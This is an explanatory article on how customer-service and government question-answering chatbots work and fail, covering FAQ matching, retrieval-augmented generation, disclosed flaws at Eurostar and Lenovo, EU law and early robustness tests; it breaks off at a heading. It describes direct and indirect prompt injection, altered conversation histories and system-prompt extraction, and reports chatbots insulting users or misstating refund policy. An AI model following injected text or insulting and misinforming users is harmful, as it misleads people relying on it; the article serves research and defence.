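# Robustness and security weaknesses of question-answering chatbots in customer service and government

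## What is a question-answering chatbot, and how does it produce an answer?

A question-answering chatbot (a chatbot, for short) is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Companies and public bodies put chatbots on their websites and in their apps so people can ask about refunds, train times, taxes or permits without phoning anyone. The company or public body that offers a chatbot is its operator. Some researchers use the word "chatbot" more broadly. Ye and Li, in *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, include any application that holds natural conversations with people, such as the voice assistant Siri.

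A question-answering chatbot gives the user an answer, whereas a search engine returns a ranked list of documents in which the user must find it. *Robustness Analysis on Natural Language Processing Based AI Q&A Robots* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2019) defines the chatbot by this contrast. A single answer is convenient, but unless the chatbot links to its sources, the user has nothing to compare it with and can't notice disagreements as they could in a list of search results.

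Live chat can look identical to a chatbot on the screen, but an employee types the replies and can call a colleague or make an exception. Operators tend to present the chatbot as an addition to their staff. When Singapore's government began testing a chatbot in August 2026, officials said it was not a replacement for helplines or for officers who speak with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). A chatbot can also abstain, which means that it declines to answer, asks for clarification or passes the user to a person.

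### Chatbots now in service

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in Britain's GOV.UK app, answers questions from official guidance so that users don't have to search 80,000 pages. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet launch on 26 March 2026, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

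The United States opened America.gov on 29 September 2026. It draws on about 29,000 government websites. Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, reports that for now it only answers questions and links to official pages. Users should be able to apply for services and track their applications through it in 2027. Residents describe a situation, such as having a child or recovering from a disaster, to AskCA, a California prototype. In China, 陈, 廉 and colleagues (2024), in *铁路智能客服系统设计与实现*, describe a customer-service system that includes a text chatbot and builds on the system used by 12306, the national railway's passenger service. The Beijing railway bureau's service centre has put the new system into operation.

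Small businesses mostly buy a ready-made plugin that adds a chatbot to an existing website. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, searched a public archive of web pages for traces of 17 such plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Many of the sites were shops, but local governments, universities and international airports used the plugins too. The researchers visited 200 sites and found a chatbot that answered on 125 of them, so the total overstates the number of working chatbots. It also excludes larger commercial platforms such as Zendesk, so the whole market is much bigger.

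### The older design: matching questions to stored answers

Older chatbots work by FAQ matching. The operator's staff write a set of questions and answers, and the software returns the answer to the stored question most similar to the user's. The steps below follow the account by Yuan and colleagues.

Suppose a storm stops a train, and the next day a passenger asks a chatbot, "Is train G7097 running again?" The chatbot first splits the question into words. Spaces separate most words in English, but Chinese is written without them, so a Chinese chatbot must infer where each word ends, and a wrong split produces wrong words. The chatbot then keeps only the keywords (*train*, *G7097*, *running*, *again*) and turns them into a vector, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with other lists. In the simplest version, the list has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if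 the question contains that word and a 0 if it doesn't.

The software then compares this vector, $q$, with the vector $s$ of each stored question. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q,s)=\frac{q\cdot s}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

With ones and zeros, this score is the number of shared keywords divided by the square root of the product of the two keyword counts. It runs from 0 (no shared keywords) to 1 (the same keywords). Suppose the database holds the question "When will the train start running again?", which has four keywords: *train*, *start*, *running* and *again*. It shares three of them with the passenger's question, which also has four, so it scores $3/\sqrt{4\times4}=0.75$. "Can I take a bicycle on the train?" has three keywords and shares one, so it scores $1/\sqrt{4\times3}\approx0.29$. The software ranks the stored questions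 by score and returns the answers to the top few, perhaps three or five out of 4,000.

The matching threshold is the minimum score at which the chatbot uses a stored answer. At a threshold of 0.6, the question about restarting would pass and the one about bicycles would not. No threshold is right for every question, since a low one lets irrelevant answers through and a high one rejects questions the chatbot could have answered. The question "Is trian G7097 runing again?" shares only *again* with the stored question and scores 0.25, so the passenger gets no answer, though a clerk would probably understand it. Richer vectors reduce the effect of misspellings, but the operator still has to choose a threshold.

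This scoring method has another weakness. A stored question about train G7098 ("Is train G7098 running again?") would also score 0.75, because the train number is only one of four keywords. The chatbot therefore needs to identify the particulars as well as the subject. Each piece of information it must extract to answer, such as a date or a train number, is called a slot.

Developers fill slots either with hand-written templates or with a trained model that labels each word of the question. Templates become outdated when the terms they need to match change. In late November 2026, train numbers new to passengers, such as V1150 and V290, appeared at Chinese stations, according to the People's Daily (人民日报) service column *列车车次上新，编码这样认（信息服务台）* (2026). A template that accepted only the letters in use when it was written would not recognize V1150 as a train number.

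If even the best match scores too low, the chatbot has several fallbacks:

- It can query a knowledge base, a structured store of facts. The software translates the question into a formal query, roughly "status of G7097 today". If the store holds timetables but no suspensions, the query returns nothing, or returns the normal departure time, which is worse.
- It can search the web, rank the documents it finds and extract a passage. For G7097 that passage might be a news item about last winter's storm.
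- It can put a guiding question to the user. Someone who asks about trains from Shanghai to Beijing might have to say what time of day they want to travel. This works only if the chatbot keeps track of the conversation, and Yuan and colleagues met one that requested a train number they had typed just before.

### The newer design: a language model writes the answer

A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece, so it can write answers that nobody stored in advance. Its training data does not include current information, such as how this morning's trains are running. Operators therefore commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and the language model uses them to write the answer.

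GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented example. Its engineers describe their choices in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and an official record from DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, covers the version on trial in October 2025. Before anyone asks a question, the team filters more than 700,000 pages down to about 100,000, mainly to keep out personal data, and splits those pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. Another model turns each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning instead of its individual words, so "back in service" and "running again" have similar vectors.

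A railway chatbot built the same way, but also connected to live train data, would handle the passenger's question in the following steps. Each step can fail in a different way.

1. Fixed patterns scan the question for personal data. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions that contain an email address, a phone number or a payment card number, and it treats any unbroken run of 16 digits as a card. A railway that issued 16-digit booking references would find its chatbot turning away customers who quoted them.
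2. A router sorts the question by type: a greeting, a request for advice, or something to answer from the documents. In GOV.UK Chat a language model does the sorting. Around this stage a guardrail, a check that blocks forbidden content or subjects, stops inappropriate questions. If the router takes "Is train G7097 running again?" for a request for travel advice, the passenger gets a refusal.
3. The software turns the question into a vector, fetches the chunks closest to it and moves current, authoritative pages up the ranking. Search by meaning copes well with rewording. It can do worse with codes, since a notice about G7079 may lie almost as close as one about G7097. Last week's notice that G7097 is suspended fits the question perfectly and may be out of date.
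4. The software assembles the language model's input. This consists of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation history, the retrieved chunks and the new question. The history has to go in because the model itself keeps nothing from one message to the next, and without it a follow-up such as "And tomorrow?" would refer to no train at all. An earlier mistake in the conversation goes in along with the rest.
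5. The model may call a tool, a function such as looking up an order or changing an email address. Here the tool would fetch the live status of a train, which is the only reliable way to answer this question. The model must pass on the right number, and the railway's own data must be correct.
6. The model writes the answer. It may state that G7097 resumed this morning when none of its material supports that. Engineers call this hallucination, which the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains as a response that contains incorrect information but presents it as fact.
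7. A guardrail checks the draft before the passenger sees it. GOV.UK Chat passes each draft through a second language model, which looks for unwanted advice and for lapses in tone and quality. A check of this kind can also compare the draft with the retrieved text, but that would not expose a stale notice, because draft and notice agree.

An FAQ-matching chatbot can return the wrong answer, but a member of staff wrote and approved that answer unless the chatbot took it from the web. The newer design handles far more wordings of a question, but nobody reads its answers before the user does.

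A RAG chatbot can also answer without first asking the user to clarify the question. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, looked at conversation logs from a RAG chatbot connected to all of GOV.UK's content. The chatbot sometimes misinterpreted what users needed because it answered straight away, and it could not handle several requests at once. A RAG chatbot asks guiding questions only if developers build them in. GOV.UK Chat now has a router, partly to help users ask clearer questions, and gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of what they want to know.

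GOV.UK Chat takes no actions on a user's behalf, but other chatbots have recently begun to. The most widely used plugin that Kaya and colleagues examined gained tools in February 2025. By April they counted 144 chatbots with tools switched on, for uses such as web searches, appointment calendars and order tracking. If a tool can show or change a customer's data, the chatbot needs to check that the user is who they claim to be, which is called authentication.

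### Who controls which part

A supplier is a firm that provides the operator with chatbot software, a plugin or a language model. The supplier of the language model is called the model provider. An operator has more control over the chatbot if it builds more of it itself.

For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service chooses the source pages, writes the system prompt, and runs the routing and guardrails. Anthropic provides the language model and Amazon hosts it. The Government Digital Service does not train the model, but according to DSIT, it watches for updates that might affect the chatbot's performance. In California, the state's Office of Data and Innovation develops AskCA on Anthropic's Claude model, and its Department of Technology provides cybersecurity support, StateScoop reports.

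A shop with a plugin controls much less. It can write a system prompt, pick the pages and documents the chatbot draws on, and switch tools on. The plugin's supplier decides how messages travel between the visitor and the model, how much authority the model should give to retrieved text, and what the shop can see in its logs. These choices affect security. Eight of the 17 plugins, for example, accepted the conversation history back from the visitor's browser without checking whether the visitor had altered it. Operators often write little of the system prompt themselves. Kaya and colleagues recovered the prompts of 219 live chatbots, and 76% were minor variations on ready-made templates.

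Chatbots can also fail for more mundane reasons because they depend on a model provider. Of 37 chatbots that appeared on their websites but did not work, 13 had used up their OpenAI quota, and two relied on a model that the provider had retired.

The operator can change a chatbot's rules at any time without changing the model. During the launch event for America.gov, reporters asked its chatbot about the 2020 election and got an answer from official sources. When they asked again while the president was still speaking, it replied that it could not answer "political questions", according to the Associated Press story *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026). One new line in the system prompt or one new guardrail can cause this kind of change, so test results apply only to the chatbot's configuration on the day of the test.

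### Robustness, security and the people involved

Robustness is how well a chatbot keeps giving correct and acceptable answers when inputs differ from those it was built for. Security is how well it withstands people who try to make it do what its operator forbids. A single weakness can reduce both. Ye and Li imagine a flight-booking chatbot that handles questions about car rental badly. Customers who ask about car rental get poor answers, and an attacker looking for such weaknesses could use this one to trick customers into giving away personal information.

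Most problems start with ordinary users, who mean no harm. They misspell words, leave out the date, ask two questions at once or ask about something the operator didn't anticipate.

A mischievous user swears at the chatbot or coaxes it into insulting its operator, for entertainment or an embarrassing screenshot. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the Government Digital Service says a typical user is highly unlikely to see harmful content, because only people who want to make the technology misbehave will produce it. That is a fair point about offensive output, but it does not apply to wrong answers, which reach people who asked in good faith.

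An attacker wants something of value, such as another customer's data, an undeserved refund or free use of a language model that the operator pays for. Some attacks would work against any online service. Ye and Li divide a chatbot into the part the user sees, the communication link, the part that generates responses and the database. They describe attacks of this general kind, such as eavesdropping on the link and flooding the server with requests. Prompt injection is specific to language models. It uses text that makes the model follow someone else's instructions instead of the operator's, and it is called direct if the user types that text.

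The remaining source of trouble is a third party whose text the chatbot reads, such as the author of a customer review on a page that the software retrieves. If that text contains hidden instructions, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to use the chatbot, and the manipulated answer may go to an ordinary user who asked a routine question. A third party can also cause harm unintentionally by posting incorrect information.

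| Type of failure | What it looks like at a railway | Who usually sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | "Trian" finds no match, or G7097 brings up a notice about G7079 | Ordinary user |
| Poor abstention | The chatbot guesses at a status it has no data on, or refuses a question it could answer | Ordinary user |
| Wrong answer | "G7097 is running", when it is not | Ordinary user |
| Offensive or off-subject output | The chatbot insults a passenger or writes a poem about late trains | Mischievous user |
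| Broken operator rules | Text hidden in a passenger's comment makes the chatbot recommend a fake ticket site | Attacker or third party |
| Data leak or unauthorised action | The chatbot shows or cancels another passenger's booking | Attacker |

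## Why have these chatbots been tested so little?

Two papers published six years apart report much the same gap in research. In 2019 Yuan and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first study of the robustness and security of question-answering chatbots, though they overlooked some earlier work. In November 2025 Kaya and colleagues wrote, with more justification, that the security of customer-service chatbots was still poorly understood, even though thousands of websites had one by then.

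Both claims are about published research. Operators also test their chatbots privately or pay others to do it. Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and continental Europe, says it uses external ethical hackers, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Such results rarely become public, so there has probably been more testing than the literature suggests, but outsiders can't tell how much or how good it was.

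### What researchers had tested by 2019

By 2017, researchers were deliberately making question-answering software give wrong answers. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by copying a few words from it. They added one misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph and did not change the question.

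A program wrote the first draft of each sentence. It took a question such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", changed the names and adjectives, invented an answer and turned the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This statement shares several words with the question but doesn't answer it. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the right answer. This left up to five versions for each question, and the program kept the one that most harmed the system's answer.

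Ordinary accuracy is a model's average score on a set of test questions. Jia and Liang calculated the average after the tampering:

$$\text{Adv}(f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $D$ is the test set, where each example has a paragraph $p$, a question $q$ and a right answer $a$. The adversary $A$ returns the altered example, and $v$ scores the model's answer by its overlap with the right one. On 1,000 questions, the average score of 16 published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but mostly because picking the worst of several attempts picks up ordinary mistakes. In a fairer comparison, which added a single sentence chosen at random, people lost about 3 points and the models about 29.

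Researchers had studied the robustness of question answering before 2019, but the 16 models tested were research software that nobody relied on for a refund or a train time. The models largely matched words, which is also why an FAQ-matching chatbot can confuse train G7097 with G7098.

Security researchers had also begun testing chatbots. In 2018, researchers sent two standard web attacks to Program O, an open-source chatbot, one designed to run a script in the user's browser and the other to read the chatbot's database. Program O filtered out both. In *Testing Chatbots Using Metamorphic Relations*, Bozic and Wotawa (2019) tried metamorphic testing on the ordinary functions of a hotel-booking chatbot. This method is useful when the tester has no list of correct outputs. The tester sends related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. For example, two wordings of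 the same request should lead to the same booking.

The closest thing to an exception is *Interrogating Virtual Agents* (Bozic and Wotawa, 2020), which describes automated security tests of several real-world chatbots. The tests were for cross-site scripting, the browser attack tried on Program O, which can affect almost any web page that displays what a visitor types. A chatbot could pass these tests and still give wrong answers.

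Later surveys have the same gap. The attacks that Ye and Li collect include many on voice assistants such as Alexa, but their flight-booking chatbot is hypothetical. For *From text to multimodal*, Yigit and Amasyali (2024) searched for work on inputs designed to fool question-answering systems and kept 33 of 557 articles published between 2017 and January 2024. Most of the techniques they describe alter a question or a passage to see how a model's answer changes. One replaces keywords with misspellings, which ordinary users make by accident, so methods for testing a public service were available. Yuan and colleagues went further by trying typos and bad language on chatbots already in service. Their claim to be first is plausible if it covers only that.

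### Models are easier to study than services

Jia and Liang's experiment would be hard to repeat on a railway's chatbot. They could edit the paragraph the model read, but a passenger can't edit the railway's notices. Their strongest attack, which added strings of ungrammatical words, could take thousands of queries per question, and a railway might well block someone who sent that many messages. The attack also needed the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, and a passenger sees only the answer.

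Benchmarks also come with correct answers, whereas someone testing a tax chatbot has to work out the answer to every question, and do so again whenever the rules change. Metamorphic testing avoids some of this work by comparing the chatbot's answers to reworded versions of a question, but it can't catch a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

Services also change without notice. Yuan and colleagues found a fault in one chatbot in their first round of tests, and its developers fixed it before the second. The researchers withheld the chatbots' names to protect the companies, so nobody else can repeat the tests or find out whether the other chatbots improved.

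Kaya and colleagues had similar trouble on a larger scale. They could not fully automate even the check that a chatbot worked, because plugins load and communicate in different ways and change between versions. They therefore checked their sample of sites by hand and automated the check for only three popular plugins. They also could not see what most of the commercial plugins sent to the language model, so they had to set up each of these on their own test site and get the chatbot to reveal it.

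All this makes testing slow and expensive, but Kaya and colleagues did it anyway, so closed systems can't be the whole explanation. Researchers also have a reasonable motive for testing models instead of chatbots, since thousands of chatbots may run on one model and a weakness in it could affect them all. But a chatbot can have weaknesses that its model doesn't. Kaya and colleagues found that many plugins pass text to the model in ways that undermine its built-in safeguards, and testing the model alone would not have revealed this.

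### Low stakes and misleading measures

Answering routine questions looks harmless, so security researchers have mostly focused on coding agents and "copilots", assistants that work inside a user's own files and programs, where a successful attack can do obvious damage. Eurostar gave the same reasoning when outsiders found flaws in its chatbot, telling City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk.

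Limited access is a good reason to worry less about stolen data, but a chatbot can tell a passenger the wrong refund deadline without having access to anything. The subjects are also sometimes serious. Health and finance were among the most common categories of website where Kaya and colleagues found chatbot plugins.

Even the security argument depends on how the operator has connected the chatbot. In August 2025 researchers reported flaws in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. Attackers could have used them to steal session cookies, which keep a person logged in, and perhaps to get into company systems, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor. Lenovo has since fixed the flaws.

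Another explanation is that operators count the calls a chatbot avoids instead of checking whether its answers are right. That count is a natural choice for a company that installed the chatbot to save staff time, and software can produce it automatically, whereas someone who knows the rules has to read an answer to judge it. But a wrong answer can count as a success, because a customer who believes it may leave satisfied and never phone, while an honest "I don't know" counts as a failure when the customer phones the helpline.

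There is little public evidence of how common this is, because operators seldom publish their targets. It is not universal, since the Government Digital Service has checked the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers in trials, and auditors have examined the US tax agency's chatbots. But public bodies have to answer to parliaments and auditors, while nobody asks a shop that uses a chatbot plugin how often the chatbot is right.

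### Small operators and their suppliers

Many small operators struggle to keep a chatbot running, let alone test it. Some plugins require the website's owner to open and pay for an account with the model provider, while for others the plugin company handles this. Among the sites that Kaya and colleagues visited, 30 of the 69 self-managed chatbots (43%) did not work, compared with 7 of the 93 managed by a plugin company (8%).

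In automated checks of one popular self-managed plugin, the chatbot worked on 53% of the sites where the researchers had found it, but on 74% of those among the 100,000 most visited websites. Kaya and colleagues suggest that many site owners lack the expertise or resources to maintain a chatbot. Some may have lost interest. An owner who hasn't noticed that the chatbot doesn't work isn't checking its answers.

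Suppliers don't make up for the lack of testing. None of the eight plugins that accept an altered conversation history showed the owner any sign of tampering in the control panel, so even an owner who read the logs daily would have seen nothing wrong.

This explanation doesn't stretch to large companies, though. Lenovo and Eurostar can afford specialists, and outsiders still found flaws in their chatbots.

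### The risks of testing someone else's chatbot

An outsider who tests a company's chatbot without permission may break a law against unauthorised access to computers, or the website's terms of use. Many companies therefore publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they may test and where to report flaws. Eurostar had such a policy, but its case shows that one can give testers little protection.

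Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found weaknesses in Eurostar's chatbot in tests that nobody had commissioned. It reported them on 11 June 2025 to the address in Eurostar's disclosure policy and wrote again on 18 June. Eurostar answered neither email. After nearly a month the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, who told it to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had no record of the report, because it had changed or outsourced its disclosure process in the meantime.

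Pen Test Partners says a Eurostar security executive also suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the flaws could be seen as blackmail. The firm's Ross Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Eurostar later admitted it had overlooked the first email. It told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing, but Donald said the firm still didn't know whether Eurostar had fixed everything.

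The flaws were fairly modest, since the chatbot could not reach customer accounts, and neither outlet reports a lawsuit. The case is therefore evidence of friction and intimidation, not of prosecution. A professional firm can carry on after an email like that, but a student or an unpaid researcher might drop the matter.

Caution also limits what testers find out. The Eurostar chatbot did not properly verify the identification numbers of conversations, so one customer might have been able to open another's chat. Pen Test Partners did not try this, because it could have meant reading a stranger's messages. Kaya and colleagues likewise ran their attacks in controlled experiments rather than planting malicious reviews on real shops' websites. Both decisions were right, and stronger legal protection would not have changed them. Only the operator, or someone with its permission, can safely test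 a live system for the worst outcomes.

Some researchers want a safe harbour, a company's public promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. A model developer's promise would not bind a railway that uses the model. In *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

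### What the law requires of operators

Laws could push operators to test their chatbots even if no outsiders do. The European Union's AI Act has rules on disclosure and robustness, but only the disclosure rule applies to an ordinary service chatbot.

Under Article 50(1), people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list chatbots for public services, customer support and complaints among the systems covered. The duty falls on the "provider", the body that develops the system or has it developed and then offers it under its own name. A city that builds its own chatbot is a provider. If the city uses a ready-made plugin instead, the supplier is normally the provider.

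One clear notice at the start of the conversation is usually enough, although the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings such as complaints handling. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

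The guidelines exclude simple rule-based replies, so the duty may not apply to some older FAQ-matching chatbots. Where it does apply, it requires honesty about what the user is talking to, so a chatbot can comply fully and still give the wrong tax deadline.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but only from high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk. A chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit would normally not count as high-risk, though one that assessed whether an applicant qualified probably would.

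These stricter duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them.

| Duty under the AI Act | Systems it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | AI chatbots that talk directly with people, including those already in service | 2 August 2026 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
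| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Even for high-risk systems, it isn't settled what counts as robust enough. Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and note that legal scholars, too, had paid them little attention.

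Liability for false statements applies more widely, because it doesn't depend on a risk category. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought full-price tickets on that basis, but Air Canada refused the claim because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this policy.

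Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the company's website, that the company was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

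The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also contains little about the technology, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning would apply equally to a stored answer and to one that a language model wrote.

The case gives operators a mixed incentive to test. The standard was reasonable care, so an operator with a record of careful testing would have a better defence than Air Canada had. But the sum Air Canada had to pay wouldn't cover a day of professional testing, and Moffatt could sue only because the error came to light and a screenshot proved it. Many customers who get a wrong answer will never find out. An operator that measured its chatbot by calls avoided would have counted Moffatt's conversation as a success.

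### Scrutiny in 2025 and 2026

The research gap has narrowed since 2025, as researchers have begun to study deployed chatbots as well as models. Kaya and colleagues examined plugins in public use, outsiders published the flaws in Lenovo's and Eurostar's chatbots, and government auditors looked at tax chatbots.

Researchers seem more likely to test a chatbot when its developers permit it. The most widely used plugin in the study by Kaya and colleagues has a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The researchers cited the bounty, the plugin's popularity and the ease of automating tests as their reasons for focusing on it when they analysed live websites. Its developers fixed the most serious problem after the researchers reported it, but many of the other plugins remained vulnerable.

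The belief that these chatbots are low-stakes is now the hardest reason to defend, because operators are connecting them to orders, calendars and customer accounts. The practical obstacles have changed less. Live chatbots are still closed and change without warning, and small operators still depend on suppliers who show them little. Legal risk also remains, though it probably discourages amateurs more than professional firms.

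Most of the new attention has gone to security, which has professional testers, disclosure policies and sometimes cash rewards for finding flaws. Someone who finds that a shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy has no comparable place to report it and no chance of a reward. Outside government, it is still mostly up to the operator to check whether the answers are right.

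## What did the first robustness study find?

Yuan and colleagues presented their study at a conference in Nanjing in August 2019. They described four weaknesses of question-answering chatbots, tried a few messages on five chatbots already in service, and measured how typos affected two well-known assistants. The tests were small and the evidence does not fully support some of the conclusions, but several of the faults still occur in newer chatbots.

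### An insult from an environmental bureau

The study opens with an example from Zigong, a city in Sichuan province. In June 2018 a resident used the messaging app WeChat to tell the city's environmental protection bureau about dust from a construction site outside a high school. The bureau's account replied, "Nobody would consider you dumb if you did not speak." Huang (2018), in *When WeChat replies are rude, officials scramble to apologize*, reports that the resident wrote back that the bureau was losing face by answering like this, and the account replied that "face is given by others and lost by oneself".

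The resident posted screenshots. After an uproar, the bureau apologised, blamed an "intelligent robot" and promised to deal with the dust. The robot's supplier, a news portal run by the publicity department of the provincial Communist Party committee, also apologised and switched off the automatic replies.

FAQ matching could explain why the second reply fits the resident's message so well, since both mention losing face, though some people suspected that an employee had written the replies. A case from six weeks earlier also suggests that the replies were automated. A teacher in Guichi, a district in Anhui province, complained to the local government's WeChat account about unfair subsidies and got the same first insult as the man in Zigong. When she sent her message again, the account replied that it seemed to hear mosquitoes.

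According to Li's *Automated rude replies from the government stuns the public*, the district government blamed automatic replies from a system run by a third party. Li describes both lines as jibes that good friends in China often exchange. Perhaps both accounts sent joking replies written for small talk when nothing better matched. Neither government explained the fault in enough detail to confirm this.

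Officials had good reason to want automation, because Chinese environmental bureaus received more than 618,000 tip-offs about pollution in 2017, over twice as many as in 2016 (Stanway, 2018, *Chinese city says sorry for mocking resident over dust complaint*). But no stored answer could have dealt with a report of dust, which needs an inspector. The chatbot should have passed the message to a member of staff.

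### The four weaknesses

Yuan and colleagues group the problems of chatbots under four headings:

- Incomplete slots: A user may mention a detail that the chatbot has no slot for, so the chatbot ignores it. Hand-written templates take a lot of work and cover only a limited range of questions. Over several messages, chatbots also fail to turn what the user first wanted into a clear instruction.
- Poor filtering of sensitive words: These include swearing, violent language and politically sensitive terms. There are too many to list, and filters also block innocent words by mistake. If an offensive word gets through, the chatbot may use it as a search term and bring back an offensive answer.
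- Unchecked search results: The researchers found that many products passed on whatever the search engine produced, without ranking the documents or picking out a relevant passage.
- Bad matching or thresholds: Sometimes nothing scores above the matching threshold. The chatbot then either admits that it can't answer or returns the best of the poor matches.

When a chatbot fails to match a question, it can admit this or return a poor match. The researchers call both responses unsatisfactory, because the admission annoys the user and the poor match is irrelevant. But a wrong answer is worse than none, because a passenger who gets one may miss a train, while a passenger who gets no answer can phone the helpline. The researchers also overlook this difference in their tests, where they count sensible refusals as failures.

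The four headings are also partly guesses about causes, because the researchers saw only the chatbots' replies, not the software behind them. The same bad answer could come from a missing slot, a low threshold or a web search.

### Messages to five service chatbots

The researchers call the five anonymous chatbots XXX2 to XXX6. They categorized all five tests as "bad language", although the test of XXX2, which answers questions about trains, contained no bad language.

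Train G7097 had suddenly stopped running because of bad weather or something similar. When the researchers typed the train's number, XXX2 replied that it couldn't find any information about it. They then asked when the train would start running again. XXX2 asked for the train number and offered a menu of other subjects, such as ticket regulations and the expiry date of rail passes. Typing the number again produced the first reply, so a passenger could repeat this loop indefinitely.

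Yuan and colleagues conclude that XXX2 used neither slot filling nor guiding questions. Their transcript suggests that it used both, because asking for a missing train number is a guiding question that fills a slot. The clearer fault is that XXX2 failed to retain a number it had just received. It also seems to have had no data about suspended trains, so retaining the number would only have produced the same useless reply one message sooner.

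XXX3 swore back at the researchers. When they typed "shit", it answered "Where to go shit". They then called it a dog eating shit, and it replied, "I'm not a dog. You eat shit." The researchers think XXX3 put the words into the wrong slots. That is possible, but a crude rule that denies an accusation and turns it back on the speaker would produce the same reply.

XXX4 was a mature, widely used commercial product. When the researchers typed "You are an asshole" in Korean, XXX4 asked what problem they were having in the process of "asshole", with the offensive word still in Korean. Any filter it had evidently didn't cover Korean. XXX4 seems to have pasted the word into a stock question where the name of a procedure belonged. Restricting that slot to the operator's own procedures would have kept the insult out in any language, without a list of Korean swear words.

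The researchers tested XXX5 in three rounds, using the same insult in different languages. In the first round, XXX5 translated the insult into Chinese and sent a voice message. The researchers count this as a filtering failure, though a chatbot with a translation function might do the same with any foreign sentence. The developers then fixed the problem. In the second round, XXX5 gave cheerful but irrelevant replies, including a remark that children who like to think become cleverer. When the insult was repeated, it replied with four full stops, more voice messages and a welcome to new followers of the account. In the third round, it replied, "System error, please try again later."

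The researchers call this last result a denial of service. The term usually means that an attacker has made a service unavailable to other people, but they report only that their own conversation stopped. A crash, a deliberate block on abusive users or an unrelated fault could have caused the error. They don't report sending a polite question straight afterwards from the same account and from another one, which would have helped to tell these causes apart.

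XXX6, another mature commercial product, did best. It asked what the researchers were dissatisfied with, then offered help with linking a phone to an account and with logging out. It then apologised for not understanding and listed its services. None of this was offensive, but the researchers faulted XXX6 for irrelevant answers and for giving up.

The researchers never define a good reply to abuse, so it is unclear which replies would have passed their test. "You are an asshole" isn't a question and has no correct answer, and a trained clerk might well ask an angry customer what was wrong.

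The published transcripts contain only about a dozen messages from the researchers, who don't explain how they chose the five chatbots or how many other messages they tried. One bad reply proves that a fault exists, and XXX3 and XXX4 clearly had faults, but the transcripts can't show how often a customer would meet one. The transcripts also give little support to the researchers' warning that such failures are disastrous and lead to recalls or withdrawal from the market. The supplier in Zigong did switch off its automatic replies, but XXX5's developers repaired their chatbot.

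### Typos on Siri and Zo

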